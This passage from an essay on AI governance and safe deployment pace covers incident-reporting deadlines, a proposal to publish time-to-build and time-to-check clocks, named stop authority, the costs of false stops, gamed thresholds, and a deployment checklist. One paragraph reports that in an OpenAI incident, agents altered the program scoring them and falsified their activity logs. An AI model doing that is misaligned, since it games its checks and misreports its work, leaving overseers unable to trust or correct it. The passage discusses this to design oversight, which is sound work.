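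More oversight can also make it less clear who may stop the process. Frimpong (2026), in *The Governance Inversion Hypothesis*, suggests that new rules lead organisations to divide responsibility for AI among legal, compliance, risk and technical teams until nobody has enough authority to intervene. Frimpong has not tested this theory, but it fits Knight, where several groups reviewed the controls and none had a procedure for disconnecting the system. An automated overseer's alarm should therefore go to one person who can act on it.

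### Legal deadlines for reporting

Two American state laws set deadlines for developers of the most advanced AI models to report critical safety incidents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives them 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, will give them 72 hours. Neither law covers benefits agencies or insurers as such, but the deadlines are a useful comparison. A process that makes 20,000 decisions a week makes about 43,000 in 15 days and 8,600 in 72 hours.

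The difference between a 15-day and a 72-hour reporting deadline matters less when detection is slow. OpenAI took about two months to understand what its agents were doing. If the deadline ran from that point, a report would be due about 75 days after the first signs under the 15-day rule and about 63 days after them under the 72-hour rule. Neither deadline limits τ, because reporting doesn't stop anything. Both let a regulator start on its ruling sooner, and a published report can lead competitors to look for the same fault.

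### Publishing the time to build and the time to check

In October 2026, Rosenbacke and colleagues proposed that AI companies publish two durations, or clocks, for each new generation of their most advanced systems. Time to build runs from the start of training until the system is ready for release. Time to check is how long an independent team with full access needs to finish a review whose contents it fixed in advance. They avoid calling this "time to understand" because a review can end while important questions remain open.

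In this proposal, the gap between the speed of building and the speed of checking is a warning sign of "review debt", which builds up when a company starts on its next system before anyone has resolved the serious findings about the last one. Each company would therefore also publish a completion rule, stating in advance what must be finished before the next important step. The proposal includes no claim that checking must be faster than building, or that a safe ratio exists.

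Publishing only the time between new systems and the time each review takes could mislead readers about whether reviews are keeping up. If a company builds a system every two months and each review takes three, one team finishes four reviews a year while the company builds six systems. Two teams working in parallel would keep up, but the published times would be the same. The number of unfinished reviews would show the difference, as a tribunal's backlog does.

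The proposal also requires evidence that somebody can stop the system. A company would have to name the person who decides, give dates and figures, and show that it has used the stop or tested it in front of independent observers, or else admit that it has done neither. The proposal would not score companies by how often they stop the system, since many stops could mean either alert supervision or poor work earlier on. It treats the number of decisions that changed after someone challenged them as more telling.

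A company could publish all this on its own without slowing down. Giving an outsider the power to stop it would take a contract, and making that arrangement last would take a law. The evidence for the proposal is mostly analogies, such as referees and bank supervisors, which its authors describe as illustrations only. Three of the four authors work on tools for reviewing decisions in this way. But publishing takes little effort and would give outsiders dates and figures that they now have to reconstruct after something goes wrong.

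A benefits agency could similarly publish how many decisions it makes a week and the time within which nine out of ten appeals finish. Anyone could then put these figures into the safe-pace formula.

### False stops, faster rivals and gamed thresholds

A false stop can hurt people who are waiting for a decision, and the amount of harm depends on what the process does while it is stopped. Suppose a false alarm makes the debt agency pause for two weeks, delaying 6,000 debts of £1,000 each. At 5 per cent interest, the pause costs about £11,500. A real fault that made an extra 10 per cent of debts wrong would cause £120,000 of harm each week, so the agency could accept ten false stops to avoid one week of the fault.

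The same calculation might favour a much less sensitive trigger for an insurer that approves treatment. The insurer can't halt approvals without causing harm, so its trigger should pass cases to clinicians instead, and it needs enough clinicians on call to take them. If it can't pay for that many, it is running the system too fast to stop safely.

The objection about rivals is more serious for companies than for public bodies. A benefits agency has no competitor that will raise debts faster, but an insurer that slows down may lose business, and an AI company that pauses alone may fall behind without making anyone safer. Market circuit breakers avoid this problem because they stop trading on every exchange at once. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest similar binding stops for AI, which would take effect only after a set number of companies had signed. They also expect customers to prefer suppliers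 who can show that someone checked the system, though they concede that without this preference, the first company to arrange such checks would bear the expense and get nothing in return. A regulator can set the same limit for all insurers.

Institutions will also try to stay under a threshold without reducing harm. An agency can settle the appeals it expects to lose, call a decision a "preliminary notice" so that it doesn't count, or start the clock late. Rosenbacke and colleagues expect companies to game their two clocks as soon as the numbers have consequences. The researchers propose that an outside supervisor keep the original logs and publish every change in the counting rules.

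AI systems can do the same. During the OpenAI incident, agents altered the program that scored them and falsified their activity logs, so a separate system should record what agents do. Random audits by outsiders are harder to game than complaints or appeals, because the institution doesn't choose the cases. Any threshold can be gamed, which is a reason to use several that measure different things.

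### A checklist

A deployment that fails either of the first two tests should slow down until it passes both. If it fails any of the other tests, that is a reason not to expand it.

1. Someone who does not gain from speed has set a harm budget and published it.
2. The pace is below Hmax / (q × h × τ), or the stricter limit for lasting harms, using high estimates of q and τ.
3. The estimate of τ comes from how long correctors have actually taken, and the institution updates it when the backlog grows.
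4. Each stage of the release lasted at least one full detection time, with random audits throughout.
5. A named person can stop the process today without asking anyone, and has done so in a test within the past year.
6. A measurable trigger stops the process if that person does nothing.
7. People can still get payments and urgent treatment during a stop, and staff know who may restart the process and on what evidence.
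8. Any automated overseer has caught errors that testers planted, including the kinds that the system it watches tends to make.
9. Permission to run the process expires on a fixed date or after a fixed number of decisions.
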